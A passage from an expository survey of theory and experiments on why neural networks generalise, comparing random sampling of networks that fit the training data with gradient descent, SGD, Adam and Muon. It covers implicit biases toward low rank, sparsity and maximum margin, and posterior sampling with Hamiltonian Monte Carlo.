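is the number of bits per example needed to record which labels were flipped. With 10% noise, H(η) is 0.47. Since log(1/p) now grows in proportion to n, more data cannot reduce the guaranteed error to zero.

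If the flips are independent of the inputs, the error of a random fitting network approaches 2η(1 − η), measured against equally noisy test labels. With 10% noise this is 18%, compared with 10% for the teacher. Measured against correct labels, the random network's error approaches η, or 10%, so it disagrees with the teacher on new inputs about as often as the noisy training labels did. Researchers call this tempered overfitting, because memorising the noise reduces the network's accuracy but doesn't destroy it. If the flips can depend on the inputs, the guaranteed bound on the error is weaker, at 1 − 2^(−H(η)), or about 28% for 10% noise.

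The result requires a network with at least 16 layers whose width grows faster than n^(3/4), where n is the number of training examples. For 100 million examples, n^(3/4) is already a million units. The total number of units must also be well below n, although the number of weights can be far above it. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that these sizes may be impractical for real datasets.

### Weights that vary continuously

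With continuous weights, the set of exact copies of a teacher has zero volume, just as a line has no area, so p is zero. Buzaglo and colleagues handled continuous weights only for two-layer networks whose training examples lie some distance from the teacher's boundaries. Madhow and Wang cover ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly between −M and M.

They count approximate copies instead of exact ones. Each copied weight may vary within a small interval around the teacher's value. Each extra unit gets an added constant close to −M and tiny weights from the copied units, so its sum is always negative and its output is zero. All other weights attached to the extra units can take any value from −M to M. These networks form a set with positive volume, and they all compute nearly the same function.

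If a network of width w and depth d computes the target closely enough, a random fitting network of width W and depth D has an error of at most about

wdWD / n,

where n is the number of training examples. The outputs are real numbers, and an output counts as wrong if it misses the correct value by more than a chosen tolerance τ. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and a constant that grows with the numbers of inputs and outputs.

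The factor d comes from a stability condition. The outputs of the teacher's units must stay within a limit, and small changes to its weights must change its final output only slightly. Each layer can magnify the change it receives from the layer before. If each layer doubles the change, the total grows like 2^d, so the copied weights must stay within intervals about 2^d times narrower. The bound depends on the logarithm of the interval width, which adds a factor proportional to d. This factor can be much smaller for a teacher that magnifies changes less.

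The guarantee still weakens in proportion to the large network's width and depth. For two hidden layers of 1,000 units and a teacher of width 20 with the same depth, wdWD is 80,000, so an error of 5% would need 1.6 million examples, even ignoring the constant and the logarithms. This bound grows more slowly with width than one based on the total number of weights, which grows with W². It gives no reason to expect wider networks to do better, but it is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that they do worse.

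Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change m of the training labels by a limited amount. Their proof adds narrow spikes to the teacher's function, one for each changed label, at the cost of some extra width and a larger range of weights. The bound becomes

W(wD + m)d / n.

If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error stops falling at roughly W times that share, where W is the number of units per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 units per layer, the guarantee is useless once more than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. Harel and colleagues prove a much tighter bound, but only for binary networks and random noise.

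### An error of exactly zero

The results so far limit the error to some small ε. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove that it can fall to exactly zero with a finite training set. A random fitting network computes the target with probability one if

n ≥ dim(all weight settings) − dim(settings that compute the target) + 1.

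The dimension of a set is the number of directions in which one can move within it, so a surface has two dimensions and a curve has one. Each training example gives an equation that the weights must satisfy. Weight settings that compute the target function already satisfy every such equation, so a new example removes no dimensions from the set of those settings. It removes at least one dimension from the set of settings that fit the earlier examples but don't compute the target. Eventually this second set has fewer dimensions than the first. It then has no volume relative to the first, like a curve drawn on a surface, and a random draw misses it.

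The theorem assumes that:

- some weight setting computes the target exactly, and the labels contain no noise;
- the network's output is an analytic function of its weights and inputs, which allows tanh units but rules out ReLU units because of their kink;
- the inputs have a continuous distribution, and the weights lie in a bounded region;
- the network matches every real-valued training output exactly.

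The last assumption accounts for much of the theorem's strength. A class label only requires the output to lie on one side of a boundary, so it usually removes no dimensions.

For fully connected networks with the same depth as the teacher, the threshold is

Σ d*_l (d_(l−1) + 1) + 1.

Apart from the final 1, this is the number of weights that Buzaglo and colleagues fix when they copy a teacher into a plain student. With analytic units, the example network above would reach zero error with 23,042 examples. This count isn't divided by ε because each exact output carries far more information than a label.

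For networks without nonlinear units, the threshold depends only on the size of the teacher. But we can learn little about random sampling from this case, because such a network can compute only a linear function plus a constant. That function is determined by one more example than the network has inputs. The theorem's threshold is higher than this, so at the threshold, every network that fits the examples exactly is correct, regardless of how it was found.

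Yoshida and colleagues also cover weights within a small distance of an exact fit. Guess and check, however, accepts networks by their loss rather than their distance in weight space. On MNIST, the researchers estimated the threshold for LeNet and found low test loss beyond it. But guess and check was too slow, so they trained the networks with Adam, and the experiment tests the theorem only if Adam behaves like random sampling. A search without gradients gave largely similar results, though it may have had its own bias.

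### Where random sampling fails and gradient descent succeeds

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. The task is to recover an unknown table of numbers, W*, from n measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. W* has low rank, which means that a few patterns generate all its rows. In a table of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. The learner represents its guess as a product of d matrices,

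W = W_d ... W_2 W_1,

with an optional nonlinear rule between them. Here d is the depth, and the inner size of the matrices, k, is the width. The test measures how well W predicts new measurements that are independent of the training ones, in the sense that no combination of the training measurements gives any information about them.

Their first theorem is that, as the width k grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing a single random network and ignoring the training data. This holds for linear and tanh networks, and for any other network whose activation rule satisfies σ(−x) = −σ(x) and some mild conditions. For Gaussian weights, the difference between the two methods shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

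The reason is easiest to see with two matrices. Each entry of W is a sum of k products of random weights. By the central limit theorem, the entries approach independent Gaussian variables as k grows. In that limit, measuring some entries gives no information about the rest. So although the sampling is uniform over weights in the usual loose sense, it predicts new measurements no better than a uniform draw over functions would.

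For gradient descent, Alexander and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues. With two matrices and no nonlinear rule, gradient descent from very small random weights recovers W* with low error, and the chance of failure falls exponentially as the width grows. The theorem requires measurements that roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, which random measurements usually do. Together, the two theorems show a case where gradient descent generalises and guess and check doesn't. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first formal proof of its kind.

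The comparison has two weaknesses. The theorem for gradient descent requires starting weights whose variance shrinks at least as fast as k^(−13.5), whereas the theorem for guess and check uses a standard scale. The theorem for guess and check also keeps the permitted training loss fixed as the width grows, so at each width guess and check might still generalise if it accepted only networks with a much smaller loss. The paper proves a version without a fixed loss, but under stricter assumptions.

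Depth has the opposite effect. If W* has rank one and the network is linear, the chance that guess and check fails to generalise falls at least as fast as 1/d as the depth d grows. The product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so after rescaling it is close to a rank-one matrix. The function prior therefore favours the kind of target that the theorem assumes. A target of higher rank might not benefit from depth in this way. The paper has no theorem on how gradient descent changes with depth.

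In experiments with five-by-five tables of rank one and 15 measurements, guess and check did worse as networks got wider and better as they got deeper. Gradient descent did well throughout on linear and tanh networks, up to the maximum depth of ten. The same trends appeared with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative sums instead of replacing them with zero, but gradient descent did less well there. Each combination had only eight trials.

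These results are compatible with the guarantees for random networks. The bounds of Buzaglo and colleagues and of Madhow and Wang grow with the width of the large network, so for a fixed number of examples they guarantee nothing in the limit where guess and check fails. The zero-error theorem also gives no guarantee here. For a five-by-five table and two wide matrices, it requires at least 26 measurements, but 25 independent measurements already determine any table.

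### Why the findings on width and depth differ

The experiments on image networks don't show the same trends as matrix factorisation. The table gives the effect on random networks that fit the data.

| Study | Networks | More width | More depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Image networks with continuous weights | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Image networks with weights of −1 and +1 | Better | Mixed |
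| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse, down to chance | Better |

Chiang and colleagues had also reported that width helps, but that finding depended on how they normalised the loss.

One likely reason that width has different effects is how the test inputs relate to the training inputs. In matrix factorisation, the test measurements are chosen to have nothing in common with the training ones. Two images of sevens are alike, and even an infinitely wide random network tends to give them similar outputs. Accordingly, the infinitely wide networks of Mingard and colleagues did well on handwritten digits. Great width therefore reduces random sampling to chance performance when the network's outputs on new inputs become independent of its outputs on the training inputs, but not in general.

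The effect of width may also depend on which weights are allowed, though nobody appears to have tested this. The copying argument relies on switching off extra units by setting weights or scales to zero. The networks of Pakman and colleagues have no zero weights, so extra units would have to cancel each other out, and the theorems above don't cover these networks.

For depth, the match between the function prior and the target seems to matter more. Depth pushes linear networks towards rank one, which helps because the target has rank one. Teney and colleagues found that depth made the functions of random tanh networks more complex, which would help with some targets and hurt with others. The depth theorem also assumes that the product of the matrices is rescaled, while Peleg and Hein used ordinary LeNets.

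The theorems are also not useful for the small training sets in some of these experiments. With 16 images, the formula of Buzaglo and colleagues can't guarantee an error below 43% for any value of p, because the confidence term alone is too large. Peleg and Hein measured an error of about 17%, so the formula can't explain the accuracy they observed or its dependence on width.

### From random networks to trained ones

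If random fitting networks generalise well, then good generalisation in that setting doesn't require a preference added by the optimiser. This doesn't show that SGD returns such networks, because the theorems describe the posterior P_B(f|S) and their proofs don't involve gradients, learning rates or starting points.

Buzaglo and colleagues note that, when bad solutions fill only a tiny share of the fitting weights, a training method that generalises badly must have a strong tendency to end in that share. This does not rule out bad generalisation, because a method that follows gradients can end in the same small region every time. The transformers that showed grokking came close to this when they first memorised the training examples.

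Yoshida and colleagues introduce their theorem by claiming that SGD increasingly appears to sample uniformly from the weights that fit. They cite experiments by Valle Pérez, Mingard, Chiang and their colleagues, but not those by Peleg and Hein, who found a clear difference between SGD and uniform sampling. The theorem doesn't depend on the claim and can't support it.

A proof that random sampling fails bears more directly on SGD, because if gradient descent almost always recovers the target while random networks that fit the data almost never do, the two can't have the same distribution. In wide two-layer matrix factorisation, gradient descent from small weights therefore doesn't sample uniformly from the weights that fit, at least when the random networks have weights of standard size and the permitted loss is fixed. Gradient descent succeeds there because it favours low-rank tables, while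 wide random networks of this kind don't.

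## Which fitting solution the optimiser selects: theorems and controlled experiments

Gradient descent and random sampling give exactly the same results in ordinary linear regression but completely different results in wide matrix factorisation. A small example shows why they agree in linear regression and why they differ elsewhere.

### Linear regression, where gradient descent samples the posterior

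Take a linear model with two weights, whose output is w1x1 + w2x2, and one training example with input (1, 2) and correct output 5. The weights fit if

w1 + 2w2 = 5,

which is a line in the plane of weights. Every point on the line is a different function.

If the loss is r²/2, where r = w1 + 2w2 − 5 is the error, its gradient is r × (1, 2). This vector is at right angles to the line, so each step moves the weights straight towards the line. With small enough steps, gradient descent ends at the nearest fitting point:

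w_end = w_start + (5 − w1 − 2w2)/5 × (1, 2),

where w1 and w2 are the starting weights. From zero it reaches (1, 2), and from (2, −1) it reaches (3, 1).

Now let both weights start as independent standard Gaussian variables. We can describe any weight setting by its position across the line and its position along it:

a = (w1 + 2w2)/√5, b = (2w1 − w2)/√5.

These two directions are perpendicular, so a and b are also independent standard Gaussians. To get the posterior, we keep only the settings with a = √5. Because b is independent of a, it is still a standard Gaussian. Gradient descent changes a to √5 and does not change b, so its endpoints have the same distribution as the posterior. Here P_SGD equals P_B exactly, and neither is uniform over functions, since functions near (1, 2) are more likely than distant ones.

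The argument extends to any number of weights and examples, as long as some choice of weights fits all the examples. Every gradient, whether from the full dataset or a small batch, is a combination of training inputs, so training never changes the weights in directions perpendicular to all those inputs. *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus, 2024) notes that full-batch gradient descent and SGD reach the same solution in linear regression with more weights than examples.

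Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani described this way of sampling in *Sample-then-optimize posterior sampling for Bayesian linear models* (2017), a paper for the Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference workshop. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) credits an earlier version to Papandreou and Yuille (2010).

Gradient descent samples the posterior only if the starting weights have the same spread in every direction, measured in the coordinates being trained. If w1 starts with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the posterior average moves to (2.5, 1.25), because w1 now varies more and accounts for more of the output. The endpoints of gradient descent still average (1, 2). If we instead train v = w1/2, which has a standard deviation of 1, gradient descent samples the posterior again.

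### Very wide networks

A network's last layer is a linear model of the previous layer's outputs, so training only that layer, with the earlier layers frozen at random values, is linear regression. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that this procedure samples the exact posterior in the limit of infinite width. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes the procedure as a very special case of gradient-based training.

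Training all the layers breaks the match. With the squared loss and very small steps, an infinitely wide network changes linearly with its weights. After training on a single example (x, y), its output on another input x* is

f_end(x*) = f_start(x*) + ρ × (y − f_start(x)), with ρ = Θ(x*, x)/Θ(x, x).

Here Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. The formula for sampling from the posterior has the same form, but with ρ = K(x*, x)/K(x, x), where K is the covariance between a random network's outputs on two inputs. The last layer contributes K to Θ, and the earlier layers contribute the rest. Θ and K are generally not proportional, so they give different values of ρ.

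Suppose random outputs on x and x* each have variance 1 and covariance 0.5, while the ratio for Θ is 0.4. If y = 1, the posterior for the output on x* has mean 0.5 and variance 0.75. Gradient descent gives mean 0.4 and variance 0.76. Both distributions are Gaussian, but Lee and colleagues point out that the one from gradient descent is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. An exception is a network with an identity activation function and no biases, where Θ and K are proportional.

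He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace the mismatch to the start of training. All layers contribute to the learning, but the random starting output has only the variance K, which lacks the part from the earlier layers. He et al. add a fixed random function to each network to supply the missing variance, and prove that the trained networks then sample exactly from a Bayesian posterior. This posterior is not P_B, because its prior has covariance Θ, while the original network's function prior P(f) has covariance K.

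The theorem does not show that the difference is large, and Mingard and colleagues found similar average errors for the two infinite-width models on handwritten digits. The theorem also describes a regime in which individual weights barely move. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images and found that the relative change in the input and output weights shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the width. Chizat and colleagues argue that this regime may be too simple to describe realistic networks.

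### Classification and the maximum margin

In regression, training can stop once the outputs are exactly right, but the two-class cross-entropy (logistic) loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), never reaches zero. So if a linear classifier can separate the training examples, gradient descent increases its weights without limit. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that, from any starting weights, the direction of the weights still converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

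For example, suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both labelled "positive", and a classifier answers "positive" when w1x1 + w2x2 is above zero. The classifier fits whenever both weights are positive, so their direction can be any angle between 0° and 90°. The directions of Gaussian weights that fit are spread evenly over this range. Under gradient descent, each weight grows at the rate 1/(1 + e^w), which falls as the weight grows. The smaller weight therefore grows faster, so the ratio of the two weights approaches 1 and their direction approaches 45°.

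The two methods classify new inputs differently. A classifier labels (2, −1) as positive if its angle is below 63.4°, which is true of about 70% of posterior draws and, in the limit, all gradient descent runs.

The middle of the range is also a better guess at the correct direction than a random point in the range. Suppose the correct direction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0° and 90°, and that test inputs point in all directions equally often. The maximum-margin classifier, at 45°, is then 22.5° from the correct direction on average and mislabels 12.5% of inputs. A posterior draw is 30° away on average and mislabels 16.7%. If more examples of the same length narrow the range, both error rates shrink in proportion, so the posterior draw still makes a third more errors.

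Convergence can be extremely slow. If training starts at (1, 50), a billion steps of size one bring w1 only to about 21, while w2 hardly moves. The classifier still labels (2, −1) as negative, and that label changes only after about 70 billion steps. Soudry and colleagues prove that the direction converges only logarithmically relative to the loss, and suggest this as one reason it can help to keep training after all the labels are right. In a run of ordinary length, the starting weights can still decide the result, as they did when Peleg and Hein trained LeNets from large weights.

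Which solution is selected depends on the loss as well as the optimiser. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of 1/z. The result covers linear networks of any depth but doesn't hold for losses that fall more slowly.

Nonlinear networks show a similar tendency. Lyu and Li (2020), as summarised in *Position* (2026), extended the theory to networks whose outputs scale with a power of their weights, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR, normalised margins kept growing after the networks had fitted the training data.

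### Why small starting weights lead to low rank

In matrix factorisation, gradient descent from small weights favours tables of low rank because it learns strong patterns much faster than weak ones.

Consider the strength w of a single pattern, represented as w = uv, and let u and v start out equal. If the data call for strength s and the loss is (w − s)²/2, then with very small steps w grows at the rate

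dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

Growth is proportional to w, so a tiny pattern grows exponentially but slowly at first. Suppose two patterns begin at one millionth, and their target strengths, set by the data, are 3 and 1. When the stronger pattern has reached 0.75, the weaker one is still at 0.0001. If the strong pattern alone can fit the measurements, the error disappears before the weak pattern becomes noticeable, and training ends close to rank one. Otherwise, the next pattern starts to grow.

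In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) study matrices learned as the product of two others. They prove, under some assumptions, that gradient descent with tiny steps from infinitesimally small weights follows the same path as an algorithm that raises the rank only as needed. They also construct counterexamples to a conjecture from *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) that gradient descent from such weights finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the strengths of its separate patterns.

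These counterexamples help address a weakness in the comparison by Alexander and colleagues, who started gradient descent from much smaller weights than they used for guess and check. Drawing the guess-and-check weights from an equally narrow Gaussian would remove that difference, but the two methods would still disagree in at least some cases. When a very narrow Gaussian is conditioned on fitting the data, nearly all its probability falls on the smallest weights that fit. For a product of two sufficiently wide matrices, these weights give the fitting table with the smallest nuclear norm, and Li and colleagues show that gradient descent sometimes selects a different table.

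Whether gradient descent selects a low-rank solution depends on the starting weights. According to *Limitations of Implicit Bias in Matrix Sensing* (2020), gradient descent from a high-rank start generally has no bias towards the correct low-rank matrix unless the starting weights are close to zero. More depth strengthens the bias towards low rank. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) reports that small singular values grow more slowly and large ones faster in deeper products, and Li and colleagues show that products of three or more matrices are much less sensitive to the size of the starting weights.

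### What batch noise and step size add

The theorems on margins and low rank concern gradient descent on the full training set, usually with infinitely small steps. SGD adds noise, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that this noise would make SGD sample from a posterior over weights if it had the right strength, stayed constant during training and was equal in all directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) tunes constant-step SGD so that the weights it visits approximate the posterior in linear and logistic regression.

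But when a network can fit every example exactly under the squared loss, the noise in SGD's updates disappears at a perfect fit, because each example's gradient is zero there. SGD then stops at one solution rather than continuing to move among the weights that fit, though the noise can still affect which solution it reaches.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, work out this effect for a simple model. Its predictions are linear in the inputs, but it represents each coefficient as a difference of two squares:

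β_i = p_i² − q_i².

All the weights p_i and q_i start at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero. Woodworth and colleagues had already shown that, when α is large, gradient descent with infinitely small steps finds the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. As α approaches zero, the solution it finds approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is usually sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero.

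The earlier regression problem, now written β1 + 2β2 = 5, shows the change. Gradient descent multiplies p_i by some factor and divides q_i by the same factor, and the logarithm of the factor is proportional to the input x_i. This gives

β1 = 2α² sinh(k), β2 = 2α² sinh(2k),

where sinh(k) = (e^k − e^(−k))/2 and k takes the value at which the coefficients fit. For small k, sinh is nearly linear, so β2 is about twice β1. A small α requires a large k, where sinh grows exponentially and β2 dominates.

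| Starting weight α | β1 | β2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 |

With infinitely small steps the product p_i q_i stays at α² throughout training. With steps of size γ, an example whose prediction is off by r changes the weights as follows:

p_i → p_i (1 − γ r x_i), q_i → q_i (1 + γ r x_i).

The product is therefore multiplied by 1 − γ²r²x_i², so it shrinks whatever the sign of the error. Similarly, a sum of money that gains 10% and then loses 10% ends at 99% of its original value. A smaller product corresponds to a smaller α, so SGD reaches the solution that gradient descent would have reached from smaller initial weights.

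Full-batch training with finite steps also shrinks the product, but less, because it averages r × x_i over the examples before squaring. For example, if r × x_i is +1 for half the examples and −1 for the other half, the full gradient is zero and the product stays the same. SGD with batches of one example and γ = 0.1 would shrink the product by 1% at every step.

Pesme and colleagues prove the result for a continuous-time model of SGD. If the step size is below a stated limit, training converges with high probability to a solution that fits the data. It is the solution that gradient descent with tiny steps would reach from

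α_i,eff = α_i × exp(−2γ m_i ∫ L dt),

where m_i is the mean square of input i over the training set and L is the training loss. The integral adds up the loss over the whole of training, so the slower the loss falls, the stronger the bias towards sparse solutions.

In their experiments, only five of the correct function's 100 coefficients were nonzero, and the training set had 40 examples. SGD and full-batch gradient descent used the same step size, the largest at which both still converged. SGD generalised better at every starting size tried. For a more direct test, they ran SGD from a starting size of α = 0.01, used its losses to calculate the effective starting weights, and ran full-batch gradient descent from those weights. This second run converged to nearly the same solution as SGD.

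This is an optimiser bias with a known cause and a formula for its size. It improves generalisation here because the correct function is sparse, but it could worsen it if many small coefficients mattered. The bias also depends on the initialisation. For large α, Pesme and colleagues expect the two methods to find the same solution, as in ordinary linear regression.

### Selection by noise and parameterisation

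Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, give a geometric account of the same mechanism. They write a coefficient as w = uv. Doubling u and halving v leaves w unchanged, so each function corresponds to a whole curve of weight settings. The quantity

χ = (u² − v²)/2

marks the position along the curve. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps χ constant. With finite steps of size η, each update multiplies it by 1 − η²g², where g is the slope of the batch loss with respect to w. (If u = p + q and v = p − q, then χ is 2pq, so this is the shrinking product from the diagonal network.) As long as noise keeps g from settling at zero and the steps are not too large, χ shrinks towards zero and the weights approach the lines u = v and u = −v.

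Aladrah and colleagues measure how much weight volume each value of w has near these lines. Assuming that w changes much faster than χ, they find that the volume is proportional to 1/|w|, which favours w = 0.01 over w = 1 by 100 to 1. If u and v are instead drawn as independent standard Gaussians, values near 0.01 are only about 11 times as likely as values near 1. The architecture alone therefore makes small coefficients more likely, and SGD's noise strengthens this bias by moving the weights towards these lines. In this account, the solution SGD selects depends on the volume near the lines rather than the volume of all fitting weights.

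The theory can also be used in reverse, to design a parameterisation that biases training towards the values −1 and +1. The test problem has 60 magnetic spins, with an unknown interaction of −1 or +1 between each of the 1,770 pairs. The training set has only 1,062 energy measurements, so the data fit many different sets of real-valued interactions. After 300,000 steps with batches of one example, the designed model recovered the interactions with an average total error of 3.8 × 10^−16 over ten runs. Ordinary linear regression had a total error of 893, or about 0.5 per interaction. Ordinary regression with an added penalty for values other than −1 and +1 also succeeded.

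Aladrah and colleagues added random noise to the training outputs of the designed model but not to those of the other two, so the comparison doesn't show how much the design and the noise each contribute. They also chose the settings of all three models by their error on the true interactions, which would be unknown in practice. The experiment does show that the designed model and its noise together can select a particular kind of solution.

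### SGD, Adam and Muon on the same problem

Optimisers also differ in the direction of their steps. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. Muon, a newer optimiser, makes the singular values of each weight matrix's update roughly equal.

A linear model with four weights in a two-by-two table is enough to separate the three. Let the table have rows (a, b) and (c, d), and let the only training example require

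2a + b + c + 2d = 10.

All the weights start at zero, and the step size shrinks over time so that training converges. The gradient is always a multiple of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Gradient descent moves the weights in this direction, while Adam changes all four weights by the same amount. Muon, in its exact form, replaces the matrix with the identity matrix, which has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).

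| Optimiser | First row | Second row | Prediction for b + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Adam | 1.67, 1.67 | 1.67, 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Muon | 2.5, 0 | 0, 2.5 | 0 |

The three functions fit the training example perfectly but give different outputs on a new one. Each is one optimiser's average endpoint from standard Gaussian starting weights, and only gradient descent's average matches the posterior's. This example has no batch noise, so the differences come entirely from how each optimiser turns a gradient into a step.

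*Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that, for linear classifiers, Adam and Muon both maximise the margin relative to the size of the weights, but with different measures of size. Adam's measure is the largest absolute value of any weight, and Muon's is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. The maximum-margin theorem for gradient descent uses the square root of the sum of the squared weights. These theorems identify different limits for the three optimisers, but they don't show how much the solutions differ in large nonlinear networks.

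### Changing the start or the batch size in image networks

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2020) changed SGD's starting point by first training standard image networks on random labels. They then trained the networks on the correct labels. Without explicit regularisation, the networks fitted the correct labels but generalised poorly. With regularisation, the random-label phase did not harm generalisation.

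The architecture and final training data were the same as in ordinary training, so the posterior for ordinary random weights was also the same. The experiment therefore rules out the strong claim that any procedure that lowers the training loss will probably find a good solution. It is weaker evidence about ordinary SGD, because P_SGD(f|S) averages over random starts, and weights that have memorised random labels are extremely unusual starts. SGD could match the posterior closely on average and still find poor solutions from a few unusual starts.

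Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed batch noise by training modern image networks on CIFAR-10 with the full training set at every step. With longer, carefully tuned training and added explicit regularisation, the networks reached accuracy comparable to that of a strong SGD baseline. Batch noise is therefore not essential for good generalisation on this task. But the added regularisation also favours some solutions over others, and part of it approximately reproduces the average effect of small batches. The experiment shows that something else can replace the bias of SGD's noise, but not that the noise has no bias.

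Sander and colleagues found that small batches gave better results than large ones even when added noise masked much of the natural noise from sampling batches. They trained networks on ImageNet for 72,000 steps and added Gaussian noise of the same strength for every batch size. With batches of 128 images, the added noise was larger than the gradient. The larger batches used more images in total, so a shortage of data can't explain their worse results. But training ended after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the networks had fitted the data, so part of the effect may come from differences in how well they fitted it.

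The effect doesn't always go in the same direction. Full batches usually did better in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, while in Mingard and colleagues' experiments the direction depended on the loss.

### How large a departure from the posterior these differences imply

The posterior P_B(f|S) doesn't depend on the optimiser. If two optimisers return different distributions over functions under the same conditions, at most one of those distributions can equal the posterior. Exact sampling from the posterior therefore can't be a general property of gradient training.

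The difference between two optimisers' average errors also gives a lower bound on how far at least one of them is from the posterior. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of functions. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no functions in common. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the difference in average error is at most D. If the two optimisers' distributions are D apart, at least one of them is D/2 or more from the posterior.

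Mingard and colleagues found that the average errors of Adagrad and RMSprop on handwritten digits differed by 1.6 percentage points. If we ignore sampling error, D is at least 0.016, so at least one of the optimisers is at least 0.008 from the posterior. On this evidence alone, both could still agree with the posterior on 99% of their probability. The posterior would then approximate the optimisers well enough to explain why the networks generalise at all, but not why one optimiser does better than another.

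Similar error rates, however, put no upper limit on D. The neural tangent kernel model of the same digit network nearly matched the posterior's average error, but its samples missed functions that held 22.5% of the posterior's probability, so D is at least about 0.22. That is more than ten times the minimum distance between Adagrad and RMSprop, even though the gap in average error is only a twentieth of the gap between those two optimisers.

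## Evidence from larger networks

Drawing weights at random until a network fits the training data is infeasible for networks and training sets of ordinary size. One team used 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs to study the posterior. Even if random networks that fit the earlier photographs labelled each new one correctly 90% of the time, only about one draw in 10^1,874 would fit them all. The Wang-Landau walkers of Pakman and colleagues avoid the wait for such a rare draw, but they still took almost 27 days for 600 images.

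Researchers have therefore studied parts of the problem. Some run long Markov chains to approximate the posterior, and some estimate the volume of weight space around a single trained network. Others train the same network many times from different random seeds, which samples the optimiser distribution P_SGD(f|S) but gives no information about the posterior.

### Sampling the posterior with Markov chains

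A Markov chain moves randomly from one weight setting to the next, and each move depends only on the current setting. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) chooses the moves so that, in the long run, the chain visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where low ground means high probability. For each move, the particle gets a random push and slides for many small steps, each of which requires computing the gradient on the full training set. HMC then accepts or rejects the new position in a way that corrects the errors from finite steps.

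Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a 20-layer image network using 512 specialised processors. Each round took 70,248 steps. The three chains ran for 290 rounds each and together needed as much computation as 60 million passes of SGD through the training images.

The posterior they sampled differs slightly from P_B(f|S). It is

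p(θ|S) ∝ e^(−total loss) × p(θ),

where the total loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses on all training examples, and p(θ) is a Gaussian that gives every weight a variance of 0.2. Unlike P_B, this posterior also favours networks that are confident in the correct labels. If two networks fit every example but have total losses of 10 and 20, it favours the first by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

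The researchers averaged the predictions of all the HMC samples and compared the result with SGD's predictions. They used ordinary test images and copies corrupted in 16 ways, such as by adding noise. "Agreement" is the share of images on which a method's top label matches HMC's. HMC's own agreement score compares one chain with the other two.

| | HMC average | One SGD network | Average of 50 SGD networks |
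|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary images | 89.6% | 83.4% | 88.5% |
| Agreement, ordinary images | 94.0% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy, corrupted images | 70.9% | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Agreement, corrupted images | 86.0% | 72.0% | 79.3% |

The average of 50 SGD networks is a fairer test of whether SGD samples the posterior than the single network, because a single posterior sample would also disagree with the average of many. If SGD sampled this posterior, the 50-network average should agree with HMC almost as well as one HMC chain agrees with the others. Its agreement is only 2.5 points lower than that on ordinary images, but 6.7 points lower on corrupted images, where the SGD networks are more accurate than HMC.

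These results give a rough lower bound on D, the distance between the two distributions over functions, because D is at least the difference between their average predictions on any image. For ordinary images, Izmailov and colleagues measured an average difference of 0.115 between HMC and the 50 SGD networks, compared with 0.074 between HMC chains. If we subtract the second number to allow for sampling error, D is at least about 0.04. The same calculation for corrupted images gives about 0.09, so SGD and this posterior differ more clearly on unusual inputs.

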